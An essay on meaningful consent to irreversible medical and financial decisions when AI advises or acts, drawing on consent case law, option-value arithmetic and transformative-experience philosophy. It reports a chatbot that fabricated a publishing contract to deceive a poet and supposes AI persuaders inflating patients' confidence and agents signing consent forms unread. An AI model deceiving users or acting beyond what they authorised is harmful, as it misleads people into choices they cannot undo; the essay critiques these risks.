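# Meaningful consent to irreversible decisions recommended or carried out by AI

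## What makes consent valid?

Informed consent is a person's free authorisation of an act, given with the capacity to decide and an understanding of what matters to the choice. Doctors need it before they operate, and scientists before they experiment on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes its main role as making intrusions legitimate, since a substantial intrusion on a capable adult's body is impermissible without it, even if it would help her and her physicians recommend it. The requirement became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century. Looser kinds of consent also legitimise commercial transactions, where a signature can commit someone's pension or savings. AI systems now take part in many such choices, including some that are irreversible.

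In an invented case, Helen, a 46-year-old singing teacher, is considering a sleeve gastrectomy, an irreversible weight-loss operation that removes most of the stomach. Over three evenings she discusses it with a chatbot, telling it about her weight, the state of her knees, her dread of anaesthetics and her worries about her voice. The chatbot answers every question at length, and by the third evening she has made up her mind. At the clinic, the surgeon spends fifteen minutes with her, hears that she has "read up on it", goes over the main risks and hands her a form, which she signs. Has she consented?

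Bioethicists usually divide valid consent into five elements. Disclosure means that someone gave Helen the material information, which is whatever a reasonable person, or Helen in particular, would consider significant to the decision. Understanding means that she grasped that information. Voluntariness means that no one controlled her decision through coercion, manipulation or undue influence. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. Some writers require more capacity when the stakes are higher. Authorisation is the act of giving permission. Even if Helen has decided that she wants the operation, she hasn't authorised it until she tells the surgeon to go ahead.

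A patient can pass four of these tests and fail the fifth. She may be capable and under no pressure but still wrong about what she is agreeing to, so *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophical article, treats competence and voluntariness as insufficient without understanding. Not everyone thinks five elements are enough. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article, prefers a seven-part list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which separates the decision from the authorisation and adds the recommendation of a plan. That addition is relevant to Helen's case because she may have had her recommendation from the chatbot, and the surgeon, meeting a patient who had already decided, had little reason to make one.

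### How courts came to require disclosure

For a long time, a surgeon needed only the patient's permission to operate. Operating without it was battery, but a doctor who had explained the nature of the procedure did not have to disclose anything more. LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent* repeats the traditional account that lawsuits over information patients weren't given began in California in 1957.

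Martin Salgo, aged fifty-five, had cramping pains in his legs, and his surgeon suspected a blocked aorta. To find the block, hospital doctors injected a contrast medium into the vessel and took X-rays. Salgo woke the next morning with his lower body paralysed, permanently. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. In the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, the judges wrote that a doctor breaches his duty by withholding facts that a patient needs for an "intelligent consent", and that he may not play down known dangers to win agreement. In the same passage they left him some discretion over how much to tell a frightened patient, provided that he still made full disclosure of the necessary facts. How a doctor was to do both, they did not explain. (Salgo's side did not keep the $213,355 judgment either. The court reversed it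 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on a different point.)

Most American courts that recognised a duty to disclose applied the professional standard of disclosure, which required a doctor to reveal what doctors in the community ordinarily revealed. English judges reached a similar standard through the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did.

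The US case that broke with it concerned Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, proposed removing the rear arch of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. He put the risk of paralysis at about one per cent but thought it bad practice to tell patients about it, partly because they might refuse surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs.

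In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected medical custom as the measure of what doctors must disclose and ordered a new trial. The judges doubted that a real custom existed and suspected that doctors who testified to one might be giving their personal opinions. More basically, they thought a professional standard gave doctors a decision that belongs to patients. They required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that would probably matter to a reasonable person in what the doctor knows, or ought to know, to be the patient's situation. Doctors also had to explain the alternatives and the likely result of leaving the condition untreated. They could stay silent in an emergency or when the disclosure itself would endanger the patient, but not because they feared the patient might refuse treatment.

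To win such a claim under *Canterbury*, a patient must prove that the doctor failed to disclose a risk, that the risk materialised and harmed the patient, and that a prudent person in the same position would have declined the treatment if properly informed. The judges chose the prudent person over the actual patient because they distrusted testimony influenced by injury and hindsight. If Helen's operation goes well, she has no claim, however little she understood. She also loses if it goes badly but a jury thinks a prudent person would have gone ahead, even if she herself would have refused. A failed lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that the consent was sound.

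Twenty years later an Australian case exposed a gap in the reasonable-patient standard. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. An ophthalmic surgeon, Christopher Rogers, offered to operate on it. She questioned him incessantly about complications and asked whether something could cover her good eye to protect it, but she never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other. In roughly one such procedure in 14,000, the patient develops sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the eye that was not operated on. Whitaker developed it and lost the sight in her good eye. Reputable doctors disagreed in their testimony about whether they would have warned her of the risk.

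In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second condition is the particular-patient standard. The Australian courts also focused more on the individual patient when deciding causation. In 2001, the High Court recalled that Whitaker's trial judge had simply accepted that she would have refused the surgery if warned.

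The judges in *Rogers* disliked the phrase "informed consent" because it suggests that consent is valid only if the patient was told the risks. In Anglo-Australian law, a patient who knows in broad terms what the procedure is has given consent that defeats a claim of trespass. Failing to mention a risk is negligence, a separate wrong. The D.C. Circuit had earlier said in *Canterbury* that uninformed consent gives no authority to operate. So a lawyer in Sydney would probably say that Helen's consent was valid and that any complaint she has is about the surgeon's care, while *Canterbury* allows the argument that she never properly consented. Philosophers mostly use "valid" in the more demanding sense.

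In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court followed Australia by replacing *Bolam* with the two-limb test from *Rogers* for the disclosure of risks. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall, and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick at the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought grave injury to the baby very unlikely and believed that women who heard of the risk would ask for caesareans. The baby's shoulders did stick, and twelve minutes passed between the appearance of his head and his delivery. The loss of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy. The court found that Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean if her doctor had discussed the risk with her.

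Two passages of the judgment have new relevance now that patients can consult chatbots. The judges wrote that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the risk would affect the particular patient's life and what alternatives she has. They also described the doctor's task as a dialogue, and said that "bombarding" the patient with technical information or collecting a signature does not fulfil it. Helen had a longer dialogue with a chatbot than with her surgeon. But the duty is still the surgeon's, and it covers what she understands when she decides, so he cannot assume that her three evenings with the chatbot have fulfilled it.

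According to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a note by London barristers on a later Supreme Court decision, responsible medical opinion still determines which alternative treatments count as reasonable. Once doctors have identified those treatments, they may not tell the patient only about the ones they prefer.

The three standards give Helen different amounts of protection. Reflux is a recognised complication of her operation, and stomach acid can roughen the voice. Under the professional standard, her surgeon must mention this risk only if surgeons generally do. Under the reasonable-patient standard, he must mention it if he knows, or ought to know, that she sings for a living, since a reasonable singer would care about it. Helen's dread of anaesthetics may also lead her to give weight to a remote risk that most patients would disregard, and only the particular-patient standard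 covers that risk.

But that protection depends on what the doctor knows, and Helen confided in the chatbot. Whitaker's many questions alerted her surgeon to her fear for her good eye. A patient who has already asked a chatbot her questions may have few left for the surgeon, who then has no reason to suspect an unusual concern. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor also need not discuss hazards that the patient has already discovered, and a busy surgeon who hears "I've read up on it" could easily conclude that she has discovered them all.

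### Authorising an act and satisfying the rules

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp built much of *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) on a distinction between two senses of informed consent. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally permits a professional to do something. In the second, it is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system. Either can occur without the other. A fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation that the law does not let her authorise alone, and an adult may sign a legally valid form without understanding any of it.

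Some philosophers, including Gopal Sreenivasan and, in joint work, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, think consent can be valid without understanding if the patient had a fair opportunity to understand. On this view, a doctor who explains the treatment clearly has done his part, even if the patient does not bother to listen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the common intuition that a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try again, even after an excellent explanation. Refusals are an awkward case for the autonomous authorisation view. A patient who turns down safe, urgent surgery because of a simple factual mistake has not made an autonomous choice, yet current practice forbids doctors to operate on her by force. A refusal therefore has to meet a much lower standard than a permission to be binding. If Helen had refused surgery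 because of a chatbot's errors, her doctors would still have had to respect her refusal.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver. Everyone ordinarily has a duty not to cut Helen open, and by consenting she lifts that duty for one surgeon and one procedure while keeping her other rights. Her decision need not be ideally autonomous, but she must receive honest communication that she can follow, because the consent requirement is meant to guard against force, deceit and exploitation. Manson and O'Neill therefore saw no need for patients to hear or understand every risk, as long as anyone who suspects abuse can easily get the information.

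These accounts can disagree when a chatbot misinforms a patient. Suppose a chatbot told Helen that a surgeon could rebuild her stomach later, and her own surgeon, who explained everything else honestly, never learned that she believed it. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, she has not autonomously authorised the operation, because she is wrong about something central to it, whoever misled her. If a fair opportunity is enough, the surgeon treated her properly and her consent is valid. The waiver view could support either answer, since one might say that Helen waived her right against a temporary alteration of her body but not a permanent one. The first answer seems to describe Helen's position better, while the second seems a fair judgment of the surgeon. They conflict only if defective consent must always be the fault of the person who received it, which is hard to maintain when a chatbot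 also informs the patient.

### When a signature is enough

Most irreversible decisions about money fall under contract law, which sets a lower standard for consent. Judges ask what a reasonable observer would take the parties' words and conduct to mean, and what either side privately understood seldom matters. In the standard English example, *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine without reading the small print. The machine did not work, and she lost her claim because of the small print. Courts can undo a bargain like hers for fraud, misrepresentation, duress or undue influence, but generally not because someone failed to read it.

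The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sellers in most commercial transactions have no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood. It suggests this is because fairness, or the freedom to be spared exhausting disclosures, may matter more in the marketplace than autonomous choice. People also need to be able to rely on each other's signatures. The D.C. Circuit likewise distinguished medicine from commerce, because a patient's dependence on a doctor is a form of trust that creates obligations parties dealing at arm's length do not owe each other.

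The two regimes also differ on when a person may change her mind. The Council of Europe's *Informed Consent, Autonomy and Decision-Making* explains that patients can withdraw consent at any time under Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights. Helen can therefore change her mind at any point before the operation, which is the step she cannot reverse. Unless a statute grants a cancellation right, someone who sells a car cannot withdraw after signing, and signing a pension transfer may itself be irreversible. Contract law thus requires the least understanding in transactions where signing can be the irreversible step.

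Suppose a saver signs because a chatbot summarised the terms wrongly. If she was using her own chatbot, her position is roughly the same as the café owner's. But she may have a claim for misrepresentation if the seller supplied the chatbot.

### Four roles for AI

Helen's case left open who ran the chatbot and why. AI can play at least four roles in a person's decision, and each puts different elements of consent at risk.

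A professional may pass on an AI system's recommendation without saying where it came from. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose doctor carefully explains surgery and its risks but never mentions that an AI system recommended it over active surveillance. Disclosure and understanding are in doubt because the patient does not know the source of the advice, though whether that fact is material is contested. The Council of Europe wants patients to have enough detail to understand the scope and stages of AI use, but concedes that the opacity of many systems makes this difficult.

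Ordinary social pressure can also make consent less voluntary. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, discuss a hypothetical patient who declines to let an AI tool record a consultation. An assistant remarks that most patients agree, the doctor says that she relies on the tool, and the patient gives in and consents. The patient then doesn't mention the drug use that was the reason for declining, so the doctor lacks information she needs.

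An AI adviser informs a person or makes recommendations to them directly, with no instruction to promote a particular option. A general-purpose chatbot that Helen opened on her own phone would usually be one. It could harm her understanding, because a fluent wrong answer can leave her both mistaken and confident. Yet this role also holds the most promise, because a good adviser could have more time for patients' questions than a surgeon can spare. It could bring them closer to the position of a patient who is herself a specialist in the field and needs little disclosure because she already knows the facts. Capacity is harder for an AI adviser to assess, since a typed conversation may not reveal confusion or distress that a doctor can notice in person.

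If the clinic had supplied the chatbot and told it to fill operating lists, Helen would have been dealing with an AI persuader, a system that someone has instructed or trained to move people toward a particular option. The first concern would then be whether her choice was voluntary. Persuasion alone does not make a choice involuntary. The General Medical Council guidance quoted in *Montgomery* lets doctors recommend a treatment, provided they do not pressure the patient to accept it. Disclosure is also at risk, because a persuader can say only true things and still leave out the ones that would change her mind. *Salgo* forbids a doctor to minimise known dangers to obtain consent. That medical doctrine does not apply to a company selling an investment through a chatbot, which must instead meet the requirements of contract law and financial regulation.

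An AI agent also carries out steps, such as buying or signing, on the person's behalf, which raises the question of whether she has authorised them. Consent always covers an act under some description, and "find me a better pension and move the money" describes many possible transfers. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors blanket permission of this kind, and prefer consent to specific decisions as they arise. An agent can also complete the disclosure stage without the person seeing any of the information, which leaves her with nothing to understand and no obvious moment to withdraw. If Helen tells the chatbot to "sort it out", and it books the operation, pays the deposit and ticks the clinic's consent box, the clinic will have a completed form for a procedure she may never have read about.

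## Why does an irreversible choice demand more care?

If the chatbot had booked Helen a hotel instead of an operation, she could have cancelled and perhaps lost the deposit. Once a surgeon has removed most of her stomach, nobody can put it back. Valid consent has the same elements in both cases, but a defect in it does more harm when the choice is irreversible. People usually discover that they misunderstood a choice by living with it. If the choice is irreversible, they can't then correct it, so they and their advisers have to take care beforehand.

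### Bodies, money and lives

Physical irreversibility is a matter of degree, even in surgery. Surgeons can sometimes rejoin a woman's fallopian tubes after a sterilisation. *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret*, an article for clinicians, still advises treating sterilisation as permanent, because the remedies are expensive, carry risks and do not always work. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.6% of the women who wanted a reversal had had the surgery.

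Money can also be hard to recover when people spend it on things that have no other use. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, gives the standard example of fishing fleets, which their owners cannot readily convert to another purpose. A saver who gives up a guaranteed pension for a lump sum may be unable to buy the guarantee back, even with all the cash unspent. How reversible a choice is also depends on who bears the cost, since a £5,000 charge for unwinding an investment would annoy one saver but be more than another could afford.

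A choice is personally irreversible when it permanently changes the person who makes it. A man can leave a religious order after twenty years, but he does not go back to being someone who never joined. Helen's operation could be irreversible in all these ways at once if she paid for it from her retirement savings and it changed how she thought of herself.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth to keep. Planners who wait can still build later, but once they build, they cannot restore the wilderness, however valuable it turns out to have been. They can use what they learn in the meantime only if they wait. Arrow and Fisher showed that this advantage has a value of its own, usually called option value or quasi-option value,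 which planners miss if they ignore the chance of learning more. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared it with the theory of business investment, where investors also have a reason to wait before making an uncertain and irreversible outlay.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An operation is worth +10 to a patient if it suits her and −10 if it does not, and declining it is worth 0. The probability *p* that it will suit her is 0.6, so having it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than declining. But she can first get a second opinion that will tell her for certain whether it would suit her. The money, time and worry this takes are equivalent to a loss of 1. She would then have the operation only if it suits her, so waiting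 has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is 3 more than going ahead at once.

She gains that much only because a bad result is permanent. If doctors could undo it and leave her with a total loss of 2, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. That is slightly more than waiting is worth, so she might as well have the operation now and see whether it works.

| Situation | Acting now | Waiting |
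|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.6, bad result permanent | 2 | 5 |
| *p* = 0.6, bad result undone for a total loss of 2 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Patient believes *p* = 0.95, bad result permanent | 9 (by her own reckoning) | 8.5 (by her own reckoning) |

The second opinion helps only if the operation would have been a mistake, which has probability 1 − *p*. It then saves her 10, so waiting beats acting now when (1 − *p*) × 10 is greater than 1, or when *p* is below 0.9. (If *p* is below 0.1, she should decline without a second opinion, because the operation is too unlikely to suit her for the opinion to be worthwhile.) If doctors could undo the damage for a total loss of 2, waiting would beat acting now only when *p* was below 0.5.

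Now suppose that an AI persuader raises her belief to 0.95 while the true probability stays at 0.6. She now calculates that a second opinion would lose her half a point, so she goes ahead without one and gets something worth 2 when she could have had 5. The persuader only had to push her belief past 0.9, the point above which checking no longer looks worthwhile to her. It did not need to change what she wants or hide that second opinions exist. In this example a shift in confidence is enough to cause the harm, though experiments are needed to show how far AI systems can actually move people.

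A falsehood about permanence would harm her just as much. If a chatbot falsely convinces her that surgeons could undo a bad result and limit her total loss to 2, she will act now. She again loses 3, even though she has the odds exactly right. Helen would be in the same position if she believed that a surgeon could rebuild her stomach later.

A patient's confidence can be justified. An AI adviser might raise her belief to 0.95 because the evidence shows that this is the true probability for someone like her, and a second opinion would then be a waste. But she may feel just as sure if an AI persuaded her without such evidence, so asking how sure she is will not reveal whether her confidence is justified.

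Real second opinions can also be wrong. Suppose the second doctor is right with probability *q*, whatever the truth is, and the patient follows the advice. Waiting is then worth 10*q* − 5, which beats acting now only if *q* is above 0.7. A second opinion from a clinic that uses the same AI system might repeat the first mistake and be worth much less than it seems. And if a patient neither learns anything during a delay nor needs the time to think, the delay only leaves her worse off, which is a problem for laws that require delays.

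### Refusing and delaying can be final too

The example assumed that the operation would still be available after the wait. If it becomes unavailable with probability *d*, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *d*) − 1, which at *d* = 0.5 is no better than acting now. This assumes that she loses only the possible benefit. If her illness is getting worse, a missed operation may leave her below 0, in which case waiting loses its advantage at a lower *d*.

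Nadine Montgomery could not postpone the birth of her son, and the time for a caesarean ran out while her obstetrician said nothing about shoulder dystocia. The OECD notes more generally that benefits, as well as costs, can be irreversible. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, recalls William James's observation that some decisions are forced, because declining to marry, or to save a drowning person, is as momentous as doing it. Avoiding change also changes people, as in the example Rushton gives in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* of someone who resolves in her early twenties never to risk a life-changing experience. By middle age, that resolution has made her a different person, even less willing to try anything new.

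An AI adviser that always recommended delay would therefore not be safe. If a chatbot had frightened Helen out of surgery with invented complications, her knees might have worsened for years, beyond what a later operation could repair. Whichever option closes off the others needs extra care, and sometimes that option is doing nothing.

### Choices that change the chooser

Option value also depends on when the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences over time whether or not anyone developed the land. But with some choices, people learn what matters most only by making them. In *The problem of transformative experience*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, a writer recalls facing major surgery. The doctor provided success rates, side effects and a detailed recovery plan, but the writer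 could not imagine what recovery or further disability would be like.

The philosopher L. A. Paul made such cases famous in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that an experience is transformative in her sense if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is having a first child. A prospective parent cannot assign this outcome a number like the +10 in the earlier calculation, or get one by waiting for a second opinion, because the value depends largely on what parenthood will be like for her.

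Even a known figure might not settle the matter, because the person who would live with the result may value it differently. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) illustrates this with a trip to the supermarket. Planning a week's groceries is a medium decision, suited to weighing pros and cons. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision, and the shopper just picks one without weighing reasons. A big decision may change the beliefs and preferences a person would use to weigh it. Ullmann-Margalit used the term "opting" for making a transformative and irreversible choice in full awareness, with the rejected option remaining as a "lingering shadow".

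She calls opting "a gamble on one's future self". In a footnote, she tells of a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. If he rated the life of a boring father at −10 beforehand and +10 afterwards, the sum could be done with either number, but the arithmetic wouldn't show which one to use.

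Critics have attacked both accounts. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue against Paul by imagining a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they cannot describe, so it is rational to look without knowing what the experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that someone with enough experience of that kind has already been through the transformation. She responds to the box example that people usually decide about parenthood by picturing their own future lives, and that to choose authentically they must judge the value of the experience themselves rather than rely on other people's judgments.

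Richard Pettigrew tries to fix the calculation by giving a weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. If the reluctant father gives his future self a weight of *w* and his present self the rest, the total is 10*w* − 10 × (1 − *w*), and he should have the child if *w* is above 0.5. Paul objects that this treats his future self as another person whose interests he must balance against his own. The method also assumes that a −10 before the change and a +10 after it are on the same scale, which is hard to establish.

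Ullmann-Margalit also argued that people cannot justify their most basic values with reasons, because any justification would have to start from those values. Ben-Menahem objects that people's beliefs do not rest on axioms as geometry does. People can revise even deep beliefs that lead to results they dislike, much as scientists give up a theory that keeps failing. That seems right, but it does not help someone who will discover those results only after an irreversible step.

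These arguments limit what informed consent can require. If valid consent required people to know what the result would be like for them, nobody could consent to having a first child or losing a limb. It is more reasonable to require that they know the odds and what people who made the same choice report, and realise that neither is enough to be certain how they themselves will feel. The mystery box is a good model when nearly all those reports agree, but Paul's problem is harder to avoid when they are divided.

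Ullmann-Margalit thought people could at least act reasonably, by taking small steps they can reverse. A couple might live together before marrying. Helen cannot have a gastrectomy in reversible steps, but she could eat the tiny meals of the post-operative diet for a month and see how she copes at a dinner with friends.

### The illusion of opting

Small steps can also lead people to an outcome they never chose. Ullmann-Margalit called this drifting, and distinguished it from converting, in which something overwhelms a person's judgement and gives her a new outlook. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems can lead people to drift or convert while they believe they are opting.

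Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. For months a chatbot praised his poems. It then offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance and 30% of the royalties, and gave him a real address in his town to meet an agent. Neither the agent nor the contract existed. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. In a milder example, a student takes up computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, but AI is also automating the simpler work that junior programmers used to do.

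Ji's argument builds on Paul's. A system can estimate someone's chance of admission to a course, or her likely health after an operation, but not what the resulting life will mean to her once she is the person living it. Ji argues that when a system presents a ranked list or a score, the question of meaning looks as settled as the question of likely outcomes, and people stop asking it. The danger is greatest for those with few other advisers and little money to absorb a mistake, because a single recommendation can become their only guide. Ji wants AI systems to disclose which values they assume and what they cannot estimate, and to fit their guidance to the user's circumstances, including her ability to recover from an error. Ji also wants institutions to keep records of the reasoning behind recommendations and give people second chances when an AI-guided path fails.

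Parents, teachers and markets also shape what people want, and Ji concedes that such influence is unavoidable. Ji claims that AI differs by turning a slow, revisable process into a fast, closed one. Ji gives no measurements to support this, and a domineering father can close off a future quickly too. The poet's case does not need a new concept either. The chatbot gave him false information, he relied on it, and ordinary ideas about deception explain what was wrong with that. If Ullmann-Margalit is right that reasons cannot settle the biggest decisions, it is also not obvious what ability the AI is weakening. Ji's answer is the ability to notice that a future is closing, to question how a system has described it, and to change course.

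That answer does apply to Helen. She made up her mind over three evenings and may never have noticed herself deciding. Drifting and Ullmann-Margalit's sensible small steps can look alike from outside. They differ in whether the person can still go back and whether she knows where the steps are leading, and an AI adviser could tell her both.

### Does a graver decision need more capacity?

Nobody doubts Helen's capacity, but doctors often have to assess patients who are confused, depressed or in the early stages of dementia, and many apply a stricter test when more is at stake. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, finds some agreement between legal systems that more severe interventions with more lasting consequences require stricter preconditions. In *Re T*, a case about refusing treatment, English judges wrote that "the more serious the decision, the greater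 the capacity required."

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave this view its best-known defence. An assessor can mistakenly stop a capable patient from deciding, or let an incapable one come to harm. As the possible harm grows, the second mistake becomes worse relative to the first, so Buchanan and Brock would require more ability before letting the patient decide. James Drane had earlier proposed three standards of competence, which Schöne-Seifert (2017) sets out in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*. They range from letting almost any conscious patient accept a safe and effective treatment to requiring that a patient who refuses one be reflective and self-critical.

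Mark Wicclair, another philosopher, found it puzzling that on such a scale a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although both answers come from comparing the same two options. He also feared that doctors who favour paternalism would raise the standard until no one who disagreed with them could meet it. He suggested that people may often mistake an effect of complexity for an effect of risk, since riskier decisions tend to be harder to understand.

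*The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (Wilks, 1997) defends the odd result that a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Wilks argues that a mediocre tightrope walker is competent to perform with a safety net but not without one, though his skill is the same. Schöne-Seifert replies that a patient's task is more like deciding whether to step onto the rope. Anyone who can compare walking with staying on the ground, and is competent to choose one, must also be competent to choose the other. Her reply seems to defeat the analogy. Drane's strict standard for refusals is also hard to reconcile with the rule that doctors must respect a capable patient's refusal even when it rests on a mistake.

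Wicclair's alternative was to keep the required ability fixed and ask for stronger evidence that the patient has it when the stakes are high. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the dispute: 22 supported raising the threshold itself, 12 supported only asking for stronger evidence, and seven supported neither. The two approaches give different results for a patient whose abilities are modest but thoroughly documented, though some writers doubt that they differ in practice. If the threshold rises with risk, further testing won't qualify her to make a grave decision, but if only the evidence must be stronger, she may already have enough.

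*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder. One assessor judged that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity. If only the estimate of the risk had changed, it makes much more sense to say that the psychiatrist now needed less certainty about an ability she had all along than to say that she had gained one.

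The calculation about waiting also supports Wicclair's view. Buchanan and Brock are right that wrongly accepting a "yes" to an irreversible operation does more harm than wrongly accepting a "yes" to a course of antibiotics. That is a reason to find out more before acting, just as it was a reason for the patient to get a second opinion, but it does not show that she must be cleverer or more reflective than someone making a minor choice. When delay is dangerous, the assessor has to stop gathering information sooner, whichever answer the patient gives.

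### What later regret can prove

One way to judge consent to an irreversible choice is to ask people years later whether they regret the choice. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) reports on 11,232 women in the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST) who had their tubes tied between 1978 and 1987, at ages 18 to 44. According to *Young age a factor in sterilization regret*, a news report for clinicians, the study counted a woman as regretful if she answered no when interviewers asked whether she still thought sterilisation had been a good choice for her.

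Among women who had a tubal sterilization at 30 or younger, the probability of expressing regret within 14 years was 20.3%, compared with 5.9% among those over 30. Regret took time to appear. In an earlier CREST analysis of 5,022 women, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), only 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. A clinic that followed up with its patients after one year would therefore have found little regret.

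Regret among a fifth of the younger women doesn't show that they had not validly consented. Consent depends on what a woman understood and how free she was when she gave it, while regret can come from what happens later. A chapter from GLOWM, an online library of women's medicine, links regret to events that no one foresaw, such as a new spouse or the death of a child. Some women may simply have wanted different things later, as the reluctant father did. A patient can also understand a fair gamble, take it and lose. In the invented example, four out of ten patients who act at once will get a bad result, even if all of them fully understood the odds.

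Being content with the outcome doesn't prove that a person gave informed consent. If a doctor lies to a woman about an operation, he operates without her informed consent even if she is delighted with the result.

Regret can be a reason to look for defects in consent. Chiang and colleagues found that 21.3% of US women who had had a sterilisation wanted a reversal in 2022–23. They list poor counselling, pressure, a lack of alternatives and changes in the women's lives among the possible causes. They also cite a study in which 34% of people who had reviewed the mandatory federal consent form still believed that the operation was reversible. That is direct evidence of misunderstanding, and it would count against the consent even if those people never regretted the operation.

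A regret rate can also be material information for the next patient, but only if it applies to her. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a person who cannot rule out belonging to an exceptional group does not know that the general odds apply to her. In CREST, a study of sterilisation, the probability of regret for women aged 30 or younger was 22.3% if they had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth and 8.3% if they waited eight years or more. For those who had never given birth, it was 6.3%. A chatbot that told a childless 28-year-old "one in five" would mislead her, even though the statistic is real. However, Chiang and colleagues found that childless women were more likely to want a reversal, though they made up less than 1% of the sterilised women in the 2006–2019 sample. A woman may also want a reversal without thinking that the operation was a bad choice.

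About four in five of the younger women in CREST expressed no regret, so making everyone wait until after 30 would have overridden many choices that women later endorsed. CREST also cannot show how much harm such a rule would do, because the researchers followed only women who had the operation. Its figures leave out women whom doctors turned away as too young and who then had unwanted pregnancies.

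## Do people understand what they agree to?

Some people who reviewed the federal consent form for sterilisation still thought the procedure was reversible. People who join a website usually don't even open the terms they agree to.

### What a click shows

*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) describes two experiments with NameDrop, a made-up social network. In the first, 543 undergraduates could either sign up straight away, which committed them to the privacy policy, or open the policy first. Of these, 74% signed up without opening it. All 543 then reached the terms of service, which an average adult would need about 16 minutes to read. They spent 51 seconds on average, and half spent 14 seconds or less. Although one clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, 93% of the students accepted the terms.

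The second experiment, in 2017, used 500 adults aged 50 and over, who tend to report more concern about privacy. This time the price was a kidney, which the user had to give up within six months in an operation at her own expense. Of the 500, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted the terms. They spent 81 seconds on average on a text that takes 16 to 27 minutes. (In a companion survey, participants claimed to have spent more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's privacy policy when they joined.)

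When the researchers asked about concerns afterwards, only four of the 500 mentioned the organs. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch infer that the other 496 probably missed the clause. That may be too strong, since someone could have noticed it, taken it for a joke and written nothing. But the 83 people who rejected the terms do not seem to have read carefully either, since they spent no longer on the text than those who accepted it.

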